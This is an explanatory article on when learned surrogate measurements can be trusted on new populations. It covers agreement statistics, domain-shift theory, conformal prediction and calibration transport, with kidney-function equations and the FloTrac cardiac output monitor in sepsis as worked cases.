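# When learned surrogate measurements can be trusted outside their training distribution

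## What a learned surrogate measurement is, and what trusting one means

A learned surrogate measurement is a model's estimate of a quantity that is expensive, slow or risky to measure directly. The model uses data that are easier to collect, and its makers fitted it to cases in which both the data and the quantity had been recorded. For example, the kidney function figure on an ordinary blood test estimates the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter out of the blood each minute. Measuring this rate directly takes hours, because it requires injecting a tracer such as iohexol and timing how fast it leaves the blood. Laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and put the result into an equation with the patient's age and sex. Researchers fitted that equation to people who had had both tests. Most problems with such estimates arise when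 a patient is unlike those people.

The *target quantity*, Y, is what we want to know, and X is the set of easy-to-obtain inputs. The *reference method* is the accepted but harder way of measuring Y. A fitted model f gives the estimate f(X) for a new case where only X is available. The *training distribution* is the population, with its particular mix of cases, that the fitting data came from. A *residual* is the reference value minus the estimate for the same case.

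The same arrangement is used in very different fields. A bedside monitor estimates cardiac output, the litres of blood the heart pumps per minute, from the pressure wave in an artery. A power station estimates the nitrogen oxides leaving its chimney from fuel flow and combustion temperature, without a gas analyser. An AI developer has a large language model (an *LLM judge*) grade another system's answers because expert graders are expensive.

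Mercury expands by the same law in Helsinki and in Cairo, and a thermometer's maker knows that law before building the instrument. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, points out that a learned instrument's readings also depend on its training data and on modelling choices, often with no explicit physical model behind them. That is why a learned instrument's behaviour in a new place is much harder to predict than a thermometer's.

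People confuse surrogate measurements with surrogate endpoints and surrogate models. A *surrogate endpoint* in a clinical trial is an early sign, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for a later outcome, such as survival. A surrogate measurement estimates the same quantity as the reference method at the same moment, so anyone can check it immediately by also using that method. Engineers use *surrogate models*, which Semenova, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *SMRS*, describe as approximations of complex systems that reduce computation. If the original system is a simulation, engineers can rerun it for any input they choose, which isn't possible with a patient.

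### How new cases can differ from the old ones

Suppose a geriatric clinic adopts a kidney equation that researchers fitted mostly to middle-aged people. If a given creatinine level at age 80 indicates the same kidney function as it did for the few 80-year-olds in the fitting data, only the mix of inputs has changed, which is called *input shift*. The equation may still do worse at the clinic, because old people had little influence on the fit.

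In *relation shift*, the same inputs go with different values of the target quantity. This happens in people with muscular dystrophy and similar diseases, who have little muscle and so make little creatinine. A low creatinine level, which indicates healthy kidneys in most people, can go with rather poor kidney function in these patients. Aldenbratt, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of kidney function in patients with primary neuromuscular diseases*, measured iohexol clearance in 145 such patients in Gothenburg. The widely used CKD-EPI creatinine equation came within 30% of the measured value in only 37% of them. It overestimated kidney function by an average of 27 or 35 ml/min (the paper gives both figures), when the true average was 81. (Kidney figures here are scaled, as usual, to 1.73 m² of body surface.) Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular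 filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, found that the same equation came within 30% in 90% of English patients with moderate chronic kidney disease.

Muscle is probably not the whole explanation, because an equation using cystatin C, a blood protein that depends much less on muscle, also read 22 ml/min too high in the Gothenburg patients. To the extent that muscle is the cause, though, the example shows that the distinction between the two kinds of shift depends on which inputs the model has. If muscle mass were added to the inputs, part of the relation shift would become an input shift, because the new patients would differ in a variable the model includes.

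A case can also belong to a *new category*, with no counterpart in the fitting data. For example, a power station might fit its emission model entirely on data from months of burning natural gas, then switch to oil. The model will still produce numbers, but no amount of data from burning gas can show whether they are accurate.

### Measuring agreement

To check how well a surrogate agrees with its reference method, researchers measure the same cases both ways and study the differences. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed the summaries that became standard in medicine. The *mean difference* shows whether one method reads systematically higher than the other. The *limits of agreement* are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and about 95% of the differences should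 fall within them if the differences are normally distributed. Many clinical studies add the *percentage error*, which is 1.96 standard deviations of the differences divided by the mean reference value. Clinical papers often subtract the reference from the estimate, the opposite order from a residual, so a positive mean difference means the device reads high.

For example, a cardiac output monitor might have a mean difference from the reference method of 0.3 litres per minute, with a standard deviation of 1.0, in patients whose mean output by the reference method is 6.

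- Lower limit of agreement: 0.3 − 1.96 × 1.0 = −1.66
- Upper limit of agreement: 0.3 + 1.96 × 1.0 = 2.26
- Percentage error: 1.96 × 1.0 / 6 = 33%

So when the display shows 5.0, the reference value probably lies between 2.7 and 6.7. The percentage error alone can mislead because it leaves out the mean difference. A monitor that always read exactly 3 litres too high would score 0%. The percentage error also depends on which patients are studied, since the same errors would give 49% in patients with a mean output of 4.

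Bland and Altman treat the acceptable width of the limits as a clinical judgement, which researchers should ideally make before they collect the data. They also warn that the reference method has errors of its own. If it gives different results when repeated on the same person, even a perfect new method will seem to disagree with it.

Many papers report a correlation coefficient instead, a practice Bland and Altman wrote largely to oppose. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, even if the two methods give different readings along that line. It also rises with the spread of the sample. If the monitor's errors are unrelated to the true value, and the reference is exact, the correlation equals S / √(S² + s²), where S is the standard deviation of the true values and s is that of the errors. With s = 1.0, the correlation is 0.95 in a very mixed group of patients (S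 = 3) and 0.45 in a uniform group (S = 0.5), although the monitor's errors are equally large in both groups and the limits of agreement are identical.

Bland and Altman's data show the effect. Seventeen of Bland's colleagues and relatives, chosen to give a wide range of readings, blew into a large and a small peak flow meter, devices that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94, yet the small meter could read 80 litres per minute below the large one or 76 above it, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use. When they split the sample at 500 litres per minute, the correlation fell to 0.88 in the lower part and 0.90 in the upper, even though agreement can hardly be worse in both parts than in the whole. The limits are uncertain because the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45 litres per minute.

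### A reading, an average, a ranking

How good an estimate has to be depends on its use. A doctor choosing a drug dose needs *a single reading* to be right. A health service planning dialysis places needs *an average over a group* to be right. Someone allocating ten hours of specialist time among fifty patients may only need *a ranking* of them. A surrogate can be good enough for one of these uses but not for another.

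Lamb and colleagues compared several equations for estimating kidney function with iohexol clearance in 1,167 adults at six English centres. For the 2021 CKD-EPI creatinine equation, the mean difference was 0.0 ml/min and the standard deviation was 9.3. The equation alone would have been enough to estimate this group's average. For one patient, the limits of agreement are about 18 ml/min either way, so an estimate of 47 is compatible with a measured filtration rate anywhere from 29 to 65. That range extends past both ends of the band for moderate chronic kidney disease, which runs from 30 to 59.

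Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. In the monitor example, averaging over 100 patients shrinks the random part from 1.0 to 0.1 and leaves the systematic part at 0.3. A mean difference of zero in one group also does not necessarily hold in another. Lamb and colleagues found that the bias of the creatinine equations varied with the level of kidney function, so the mean difference was zero because errors in opposite directions happened to balance in these patients. A clinic with more patients at one end of the range of kidney function would get a different average error from the same equation.

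A ranking stays correct under any distortion that preserves the order. Bland and Altman give the example of skinfold calipers, which pinch two thicknesses of fat. If the reading is mistaken for a single thickness, every value is wrong by a factor of two, but the patients are still in the right order. Lamb and colleagues found that two manufacturers' tests for cystatin C correlated at 0.994, but one read higher than the other. With values from the higher-reading test, the CKD-EPI cystatin equation came within 30% of the measured filtration rate in 72.5% of patients. After a straight-line correction to the other manufacturer's scale, it did so in 89.5%. Such a correction cannot change the order of patients' cystatin levels, so it greatly helps a user who needs accurate readings but not one who needs only that order.

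Rankings can also be wrong. In the Gothenburg patients, the rank correlation between the CKD-EPI creatinine estimate and measured clearance was 0.48, so the estimate only partly preserved the patients' order. A monitor that displayed the group average for every patient would get the average right but couldn't rank the patients at all.

### Random splits and external validation

Developers usually test a model by setting aside a random part of their data, fitting the model on the rest and scoring it on the part set aside. This catches overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its fitting data that do not recur. It catches little else, because a random split gives both parts the same hospitals, instruments and record-keeping habits. If a hospital's cystatin test reads high, it reads high in both parts, so the model passes but gives wrong estimates at a hospital that uses another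 manufacturer's test.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score measures performance relative to one evaluation dataset and one learning problem, and that wider conclusions need additional assumptions. *External validation* tests some of those assumptions by comparing the finished model, unchanged, with the reference method at a site, in a period or in a population that supplied none of the fitting data. A good result is evidence about that site, and about others insofar as they resemble it. Testing at a second hospital with the same equipment and similar patients adds rather little evidence.

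The choice of score also matters. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) fitted two linear models that infer temperature from partly different sets of sensors in a public air-quality dataset, then tested both on a later period. The models had similar average errors, calibration and sensitivity to added noise, but their outputs for the same later observations differed by an amount that varied systematically with temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the outputs are not measurements of temperature, although such models may still be useful for prediction or ranking.

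That conclusion seems too strong where reference values exist. If the gap between two models changes with temperature, the average error of at least one of them must too, and the residuals can be used to identify which. The demonstration also uses only one dataset, and Žliobaitė picked the sensor sets for the purpose. Comparing two models is still useful in practice because it requires no reference values, so a growing disagreement can serve as a warning in a new setting. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both models may have the same fault.

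### What the labels record

All these checks compare the estimate with the recorded reference value, but they do not test whether that value is what the user wanted to know. Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that the difference between the two can be serious even when the records are flawless.

Tal's main case dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. The network did well, with an AUC of 0.86 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But a second learning algorithm, trained on the same data, produced the rule that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was probably because doctors knew asthmatics were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived.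 The deaths were counted correctly, but the recorded mortality reflected the care patients actually got, and the doctors needed to know what mortality would be if everyone got the same care. Tal calls this kind of mismatch *target specification bias*.

Tal borrows the remedy from metrology, the science of measurement, where the *measurand* is the quantity one intends to measure. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. So physicists estimate how far each of the best atomic clocks departs from that ideal, and they account for that difference when they calibrate less accurate clocks. If they only matched a less accurate clock to a better one, it would inherit the better clock's errors. Similarly, a model would inherit the errors in its labels if its makers judged it only by how well it reproduced them.

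A good fit to the population that supplied the data is enough for some users of a model, but not for all. Tal argues that labels only stand in for the target quantity, and that whether they do so adequately depends on how the user defines that quantity. A manager forecasting deaths under the hospital's present practice wants exactly what the records contain, so the pneumonia model was fine for that purpose. It was dangerous for deciding admissions. Acting on it would also have caused a relation shift that made its forecasts wrong, because the same inputs would go with more deaths once asthmatics lost their intensive care.

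Caruana's network made a forecast, but the same difficulty arises in estimating a present quantity. For example, a developer may want to know which answer is correct but check an LLM judge against human raters, who record which answer they preferred.

Tal notes that more records from the same hospital would not have exposed the asthma problem, because asthmatics would have kept receiving special treatment. External validation could also miss it at any hospital where doctors treat asthmatics the same way. The problem was found because the second algorithm produced rules a person could read, and the computer scientists asked physicians about one of them.

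## Theory: what can be guaranteed before any new reference measurement

A hospital that wants to adopt another hospital's surrogate usually has both inputs and reference values for the developer's old cases, but only inputs for its own patients. How much it can learn from these data about the model's error on its own patients depends almost entirely on what it is willing to assume about the shift between the two groups.

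### Reweighting the old cases

The favourable case is pure input shift with *overlap*, meaning that every kind of new patient also occurs among the old ones. The model then errs as much as before on each kind of patient, and only the proportions differ. The hospital can average the old errors in the new proportions:

new error = average over old cases of w(X) × error of f(X), where w(X) = p_new(X) / p_old(X)

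Here p_new(X) and p_old(X) are the frequencies of input X in the two populations. Suppose 900 of 1,000 old patients were under 70, with an average error of 6 ml/min in their estimated kidney function, and the 100 older ones had an average error of 10 ml/min. The overall error was 6.4 ml/min. In a geriatric clinic where 80% of patients are over 70, each older patient gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and each younger one 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. The expected error in the clinic is then 9.2 ml/min, calculated without any reference measurements on new patients.

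Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases now dominate the average. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. In the example it's about 155, although there are 1,000 patients. If only 2 of the 1,000 had been over 70, it would be about 3. If none had been, calculating the weight for that group would require dividing by zero, and the old data would contain no errors from the group to reweight.

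Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a case at Meta where there was too little overlap. Meta wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but the labelled accounts came from a review queue that over-represented flagged content. In that sample 31.9% were scams, and reweighting it to resemble the whole platform lowered the figure to 3.0%. (The paper's figures are slightly altered for confidentiality.) But the weights varied so much that the sample failed the check on effective size, so Darmon and colleagues do not treat 3.0% as the true share either. Meta rejected all three candidate surrogates, which performed worse after reweighting than on the queue and caught only 17% to 32% of scams once reweighted.

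### The Ben-David bound

What if the relation between inputs and target quantity may have changed too? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the new error that allows for this. It applies to models that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient's kidney function is below 60:

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

The distance d between the two populations depends on a chosen family of models, for example all rules that draw a straight line through the inputs. Any two models in the family give different predictions for some fraction of each population, and ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of models. Computing d requires no reference values, since two models' predictions can be compared even for a patient whose true state is unknown. In practice, researchers approximate such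 distances by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and they take the populations to be close if it does little better than chance.

The *joint error* λ is the smallest total of old error and new error that any single model in the family achieves. Call the model that achieves it h. The proof goes through h in three steps:

- In the old population, f and h disagree at most as often as f is wrong plus as often as h is wrong.
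- In the new population, they can disagree more often than that by at most ½d.
- The new error of f is at most this disagreement plus the new error of h.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h making up λ.

One of the two error rates that add up to λ is the error on new cases, so estimating λ requires new reference values. If the old error is 5% and ½d is 3%, the new error is at most 8% plus λ, but the hospital cannot tell from its data whether that limit is 10% or 60%. Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on problems where λ is small, such as spam filtering for a new user, because people largely agree on what spam is. For a measurement in unfamiliar patients, it is usually unclear whether λ is small.

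The bound is also loose. The full theorem adds a term for estimating d from limited samples. For a fairly simple family, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each population, that term alone is 0.57 at 95% confidence, which is more than the 0.50 error of a coin toss. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what affects the error than for estimating its size.

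### Two worlds with the same inputs

A better method cannot make up for missing reference values, as the following example shows. At the original clinic, 500 of 1,000 patients were ill. A test was positive for 450 of the ill patients and 150 of the healthy ones. A model that classifies positive patients as ill and the rest as healthy was therefore wrong in 200 cases, or 20%. At a new clinic, 360 of 1,000 patients test positive. How often will the model be wrong there?

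One possibility is that patients with a given test result are as likely to be ill as before. Previously, three quarters of patients who tested positive were ill, as were one eighth of those who tested negative. If the same rates held at the new clinic, 90 patients who tested positive would be healthy and 80 who tested negative would be ill, for an error rate of 17%.

Alternatively, illness may be rarer, while the test responds to ill and healthy people as before. If 100 of the new patients are ill, 90 of them test positive, along with 270 of the 900 healthy people. That also makes 360 positives, but the model is wrong in 280 cases, or 28%.

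The new clinic's inputs are identical in the two worlds, so no analysis of them can show whether the model has got better or worse. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two bell curves and proves the general result. Without assumptions about the model itself, we can work out its accuracy in the new setting only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the relation between inputs and target quantity there. Estimating a model's accuracy is then as hard as finding the best model for the new setting.

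Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that often works. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old held-out cases below it equals the old error rate. They then use the share of new cases below that threshold as the predicted new error rate. On a range of image and text datasets, the method's predictions of accuracy were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. At the new clinic, it would predict the same error rate in both worlds.

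Assuming pure input shift does not by itself guarantee that a surrogate will be accurate on new cases. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this by placing the old cases on the odd points of a fine grid and the new cases on the even points. No simple model can reliably distinguish the two populations, but they share no inputs. The assumption that equal inputs have equal answers therefore holds automatically and rules out no answers for the new cases, which could be all yes or all no. Any answer is right in exactly one of these two scenarios, so a method's error rates in the two add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

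This construction is artificial, since kidney function does not jump between extremes when creatinine changes in the fourth decimal place, but it shows that reweighting depends on more than its stated assumption. With many inputs, almost no new patient exactly matches an old one, so the user must also assume that similar patients have similar values. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

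Refitting the model on reweighted cases has the same weakness. Another pair of examples from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues share the same old data and the same new inputs, but refitting lowers the error on the new inputs from 100% to nearly zero in one example and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

### How an unchanged instrument can give biased estimates

The two worlds also exist for continuous measurements, where the damage is easy to miss because nothing about the instrument has changed. Suppose the true values in the training population have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The cheap reading x equals the true value plus random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance in the readings is noise, so the best estimate (with normal distributions) goes only half of the way from the mean to the reading:

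f(x) = 5 + ½(x − 5)

A reading of 7 gives an estimate of 6. This *shrinkage* is correct in the training population, where a reading of 7 more often comes from a true value below 7 with upward noise than from one above 7 with downward noise. It reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1.0 for the raw reading to 0.71.

If the same instrument is used on a population with a mean of 8, the readings average 8, but the model's estimates average 5 + ½(8 − 5) = 6.5. The estimates have a bias of −1.5, even though the noise has not changed. Their root-mean-square error is now 1.66, which is larger than that of the raw readings the model was meant to improve on.

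Reweighting the old cases would not reveal the problem. Their errors had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.71 at every reading, so any weighting predicts that the model will do as well as before. A reading of 7 went with an average true value of 6 in the old population but goes with 7.5 in the new one, which is an example of relation shift.

Wealth maps made from satellite images show the same effect. Household surveys are expensive, so researchers train models to estimate wealth from the images. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, compared such estimates with African survey data held out of training and found that the model overestimated wealth in poor places and underestimated it in rich ones. If estimated differences in wealth are only a fraction k of the true differences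 (k is ½ in the example above), a trial that uses the estimates to evaluate an aid programme will find only k times the programme's true effect. This can happen even when the model fits well overall.

### What prediction intervals promise

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around each estimate, with a guarantee that holds for any model, however poor. In its simplest form, the developer sets aside 99 cases with reference values, computes the size of the residual for each and finds the 90th smallest. If that is 12 ml/min, every new estimate gets an interval of plus or minus 12 ml/min, which will contain the reference value with a probability of at least 90%.

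The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, which means that the new case could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities. Its residual is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee requires no other assumption about the model or the data. If the new case comes from a different population, its residual may tend to be among the largest, and the argument fails. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so coverage could be 95% in young patients and 60% in old ones.

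In the shrinkage example, the 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.16, but it contains the true value only 32% of the time in the population with a mean of 8.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) extends the method to pure input shift by weighting each old residual by w(X) from the reweighting formula. The method also gives the new case a weight and treats its residual as infinite. If such cases were very rare in the old data, the new case's share of the total weight can exceed 10%, which makes the 90% interval infinite. An infinite interval is useless for treating the patient, but it does show that the old data have too little overlap with the new cases.

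The weighted guarantee holds only if the weights are the true ones, which users normally have to estimate, and the relation is unchanged. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting also shrinks the effective sample, so actual coverage varies more between calibration sets. In the shrinkage example, the old residuals are equally large at every reading, so weighting makes practically no difference and coverage stays near 32%. Experiments are needed to measure coverage on real external data.

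### What changes between one site and another

Since new inputs alone cannot identify the shift, users have to ask what could have changed. In medicine the usual causes of failure at a new site are these:

- The model overfitted, or its training data contained information that is not available in actual use. A sepsis model may have learned from antibiotic orders that doctors wrote after they already suspected sepsis.
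- The new site defines or codes something differently, for example by using other units or a stricter definition of the disease.
- Users ask a question the model was not fitted to answer, as with the pneumonia model that learned from asthmatics in intensive care.
- The causes of the disease, or its subtypes, are more common at one site than at the other. Some subtypes are easier to recognise, so performance can even improve.
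- Staff choose differently whom to test, when and with which machine. A flexible model can learn that a weekend blood test or a particular X-ray machine indicates a sicker patient, which may be untrue elsewhere.

Careful developers can find overfitting and leaked information in their own data. Reweighting can correct for a different mix of patients when the inputs record what differs. Local testing habits are harder to handle because they change what an input means, even though its distribution may hardly change.

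### When knowledge of the mechanism is enough

The impossibility results apply to someone who knows only the data. A known physical or causal relation can rule out one of the two worlds. For example, a power station that switches from gas to oil can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions from the carbon content of the oil, because nearly all the carbon that enters the furnace leaves it as carbon dioxide. It can't calculate its nitrogen oxide emissions this simply, because they also depend on flame temperature and mixing.

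Knowing how an instrument errs can also be enough. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design*, work on diet questionnaires, which epidemiologists correct with equations fitted in a smaller study that also measured diet accurately. They distinguish two things that might carry over from one study to another: the noise model, which gives the readings to expect at each true value, and the calibration equation, which gives the true value to expect at each reading. By Bayes' theorem, the calibration equation also depends on how common each true value is, so it can fail in a new population even when the noise model holds.

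Their method takes the noise model from the old study and estimates the rest from the new readings. In the shrinkage example, the new readings have a mean of 8 and a variance of 2. Subtracting the known noise variance of 1 leaves a variance of 1 for the true values. The right equation is therefore 8 + ½(x − 8), which removes the bias without any new reference measurements.

Pettersson and colleagues similarly correct wealth maps by fitting a line, estimate = k × truth + m, to held-out survey data and then inverting it. In this example, k is ½ and m is 2.5, so the average estimate of 6.5 becomes (6.5 − 2.5) / ½ = 8. This corrects the group average, but here it also turns each individual estimate back into the raw reading, with all of its noise.

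Both corrections fail if the noise model does not carry over. Suppose the new hospital's instrument reads 1.5 too high and the true mean is 6.5. The readings could still have a mean of 8 and a variance of 2, but the original estimates would be right on average and the corrected ones 1.5 too high. Relying on either correction therefore requires knowing that the instrument is stable, perhaps from testing it on standard samples. That's more plausible for a laboratory assay than for satellite images, since the same metal roof may indicate different levels of wealth in different countries.

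The stable relation can also be the calibration equation, which predicts the true value from the measurement. In *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026) note that epidemiologists usually just assume this equation carries over. If researchers assign everyone in a district the reading of one pollution monitor, the paper's rule of thumb is to treat true exposure as varying around that reading. The calibration equation is then the relation more likely to carry over.

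### Using a record of earlier shifts

When nobody knows the mechanism, a user may still know how large the surrogate's errors were in previous settings. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) uses these past errors to widen the interval for a group average or a treatment effect. Suppose six hospitals have compared a cardiac output monitor with the reference method, and the monitor's group average differed from the reference average by 0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1 litres per minute. A seventh hospital has only the monitor, which gives an average of 5.0 with a standard error of 0.1.

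1. Average the past differences. The mean is 0.3, so the corrected estimate is 5.0 − 0.3 = 4.7.
2. Find the variance of the past differences, which is 0.19.
3. Subtract the part due to the limited number of patients at each hospital, say 0.03. The remaining 0.16 is the variance of the bias between hospitals.
4. Add that to the new estimate's own variance and take the square root: √(0.01 + 0.16) = 0.41.
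5. The 95% interval is 4.7 ± 1.96 × 0.41, or 3.9 to 5.5. Without the adjustment it would have been 4.8 to 5.2.

Testing more patients with the monitor at the seventh hospital would barely reduce the margin, because the bias alone contributes 0.78 to it. In simulations where the relation varied between settings, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues found that larger samples could make uncorrected methods less reliable, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

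They also tested the adjustment on online comments from 25 publications, using a classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments. They treated each publication in turn as new and checked whether the classifier's interval overlapped the one from human labels. With the adjustment, the intervals overlapped for 96% of publications, up from 64%. The classifier's intervals also grew from 0.5 to 1.3 times the width of those from human labels, so the adjusted surrogate was less precise than labelling the comments. Overlap is a lenient test, since two intervals can overlap even when one misses the true value.

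The method assumes that the next shift resembles the past ones. It models each setting's bias as a random draw from one normal distribution, which amounts to treating hospitals, rather than patients, as exchangeable. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues say that the method cannot correct for a drastic change unlike anything in the record. If every past population in the shrinkage example had a mean between 4 and 6, the past biases would all lie between −0.5 and +0.5, and a user would have no reason to expect a bias of −1.5.

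The adjustment also needs a record of enough past settings. Darmon and colleagues built it into proxymate, a software package that checks whether the labelled cases represent the population, whether the surrogate is right for individual cases, whether it's right for group estimates, and whether its bias is stable across past settings. The package flags the stability check as unreliable with fewer than five settings. With fewer than about 30, as with the six hospitals above, they recommend repeating the calculation on random resamples of the past settings, which widens the interval to account for the small number of settings.

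A team at Meta used the package on a model that predicts an effect on revenue immediately after an experiment, though the effect takes more than 60 days to appear. Over 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the true effects rose almost one for one with the predicted effects, and the relation varied no more than chance would explain. Predictions for held-out comparisons were still off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard error. The predicted effect had the right sign in 23 of the 27 comparisons, and the team decided to use the model to judge whether an effect is positive, but not to estimate its size.

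## Cardiac output estimated from the arterial pressure wave: the same device in new patients

Low blood pressure can come from a failing heart or from widened blood vessels. The two need different treatment, so doctors often want to know how much blood the heart is pumping. The standard way to measure this is *thermodilution*. A doctor threads a catheter through a large vein and the right side of the heart into the pulmonary artery, then injects cold saline upstream of a temperature sensor. The blood cools for a few seconds, and a faster flow carries the cold past the sensor sooner:

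flow = constant × saline volume × (blood temperature − saline temperature) / area under the temperature curve

With the same injection, doubling the flow halves the area. Staff usually average three or more injections. The catheter carries risks, and most patients get a measurement only every few hours. *Transpulmonary thermodilution* places the sensor in an artery, usually in the groin, so no catheter has to pass through the heart, but it still requires a central venous line.

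The FloTrac sensor and its Vigileo monitor, made by Edwards Lifesciences, need only the thin arterial catheter that many intensive care patients already have for blood pressure. Prasser, Bele and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of a new arterial pressure-based cardiac output device requiring no external calibration*, describe the calculation. The device samples the pressure 100 times a second for 20 seconds and takes the standard deviation, which reflects how far the pressure swings with each beat. Then:

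cardiac output = heart rate × standard deviation of pressure × χ

The factor χ converts a pressure swing into a volume of blood. An elastic artery stretches to take in the blood, so its pressure rises less than that of a stiff or constricted artery receiving the same volume. If the heart rate is 80 beats per minute, the standard deviation of the pressure is 20 mmHg and χ is 3.5 ml per mmHg, the heart ejects 70 ml per beat, or 5.6 litres per minute. If the vessels have tightened and the correct χ is now 2.5, the output at the same heart rate and pressure swing is only 4.0 litres per minute.

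The device calculates χ with a regression equation that the maker fitted to a database of other patients, rather than measuring it in the patient being monitored. *Fluid responsiveness prediction using Vigileo FloTrac measured cardiac output changes during passive leg raise test* (Krige, Bland and Fanshawe, 2016) reports that the equation uses the mean pressure, the shape of the wave (its variance, skewness and kurtosis) and an estimate of how elastic the aorta is. The user also enters the patient's age, sex, height and weight. The physics behind the formula is general, but χ is learned, so it may be wrong for patients unlike those in the database.

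A rival device, PiCCO, also reads the pressure wave, but staff first calibrate it with a transpulmonary thermodilution measurement in the same patient.

### Early tests in mainly surgical patients

Researchers usually accept a new cardiac output monitor if its percentage error is below 30%. Prasser and colleagues take this limit from Critchley and Critchley (1999), who combined the errors of the new method and the reference method, thermodilution. If thermodilution is accurate to within 20% and the new method is equally good, the differences between them should mostly stay within √(20² + 20²) = 28%.

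McGee, Horswell and colleagues (2007), in *Validation of a continuous, arterial pressure-based cardiac output measurement*, tested FloTrac at four hospitals in the United States, France and Belgium, with funding from its maker. Of the 84 patients, 69 had come from surgery, and only four had the catheter because of severe sepsis. Compared with thermodilution, the device had a mean difference of 0.20 litres per minute and a standard deviation of 1.28, which gives a percentage error of 43%.

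McGee and colleagues also report that the device and thermodilution showed changes in the same direction in 96% of comparisons. Their scoring was generous, because it counted a pair as agreeing even if the device showed almost no change while thermodilution showed a 40% fall. The two methods showed changes of similar size in 59% of comparisons.

Prasser and colleagues tested FloTrac in 20 critically ill patients in a neurosurgical unit. Over 164 paired measurements, the mean difference was only 0.02 litres per minute, but the percentage error was 49%. The device tended to overestimate low output and underestimate high output, as in the earlier shrinkage example. They cite two previous studies of heart surgery patients that found percentage errors of 46% and 54%. FloTrac therefore exceeded the 30% limit even in surgical patients, before anyone had tested it in a large group with sepsis.

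FloTrac seemed to track changes in cardiac output better after heart surgery. In *Assessment of cardiac output changes using a modified FloTrac/Vigileo algorithm in cardiac surgery patients* (2009), Senn, Button and colleagues changed patients' body position after bypass surgery to alter their cardiac output. With revised software, FloTrac performed as well as PiCCO.

### The same two devices in sepsis

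In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection widens the blood vessels, and doctors often give norepinephrine to narrow them again. The same pressure swing can therefore correspond to different blood flows from one hour to the next. Monnet, Anguel and colleagues (2010), in *Arterial pressure-based cardiac output in septic patients*, tested both devices in 80 patients with septic circulatory failure. Forty received half a litre of saline, and the other forty started norepinephrine or had their dose raised. Both devices read the same arterial line, and the reference was transpulmonary thermodilution, measured before and after treatment.

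After fluid, the percentage changes in cardiac output measured by FloTrac correlated at 0.33 with those measured by thermodilution. After norepinephrine, the correlation was about zero. PiCCO's correlations were 0.72 after fluid and 0.78 after norepinephrine. Monnet and colleagues also tested how well each device detected a rise in output of at least 15%. FloTrac's AUC was 0.56 after fluid and 0.54 after norepinephrine, barely above chance (0.5). PiCCO's AUC was 0.88 after fluid and 0.92 after norepinephrine.

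After treatment, FloTrac's mean difference in *cardiac index* (cardiac output divided by body surface area) was only −0.09 litres per minute per square metre, but its percentage error was 61%, reflecting large errors in individual patients. Repeated readings in a stable patient varied by only 2.0%, compared with 6.8% for single thermodilution injections, so a doctor watching the screen would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

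The comparison slightly favored PiCCO. Staff had just calibrated it, so its starting value was the first thermodilution reading. Any error in that reading entered both PiCCO's change and the reference change, which made them look more alike. The second measurement came only about half an hour later, and Monnet and colleagues acknowledge that PiCCO might do worse over longer periods. Two of the authors advised PiCCO's maker. None of this explains why FloTrac did little better than guessing, since a constant error in χ would not have affected its percentage changes.

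### Adding the missing patients to the database

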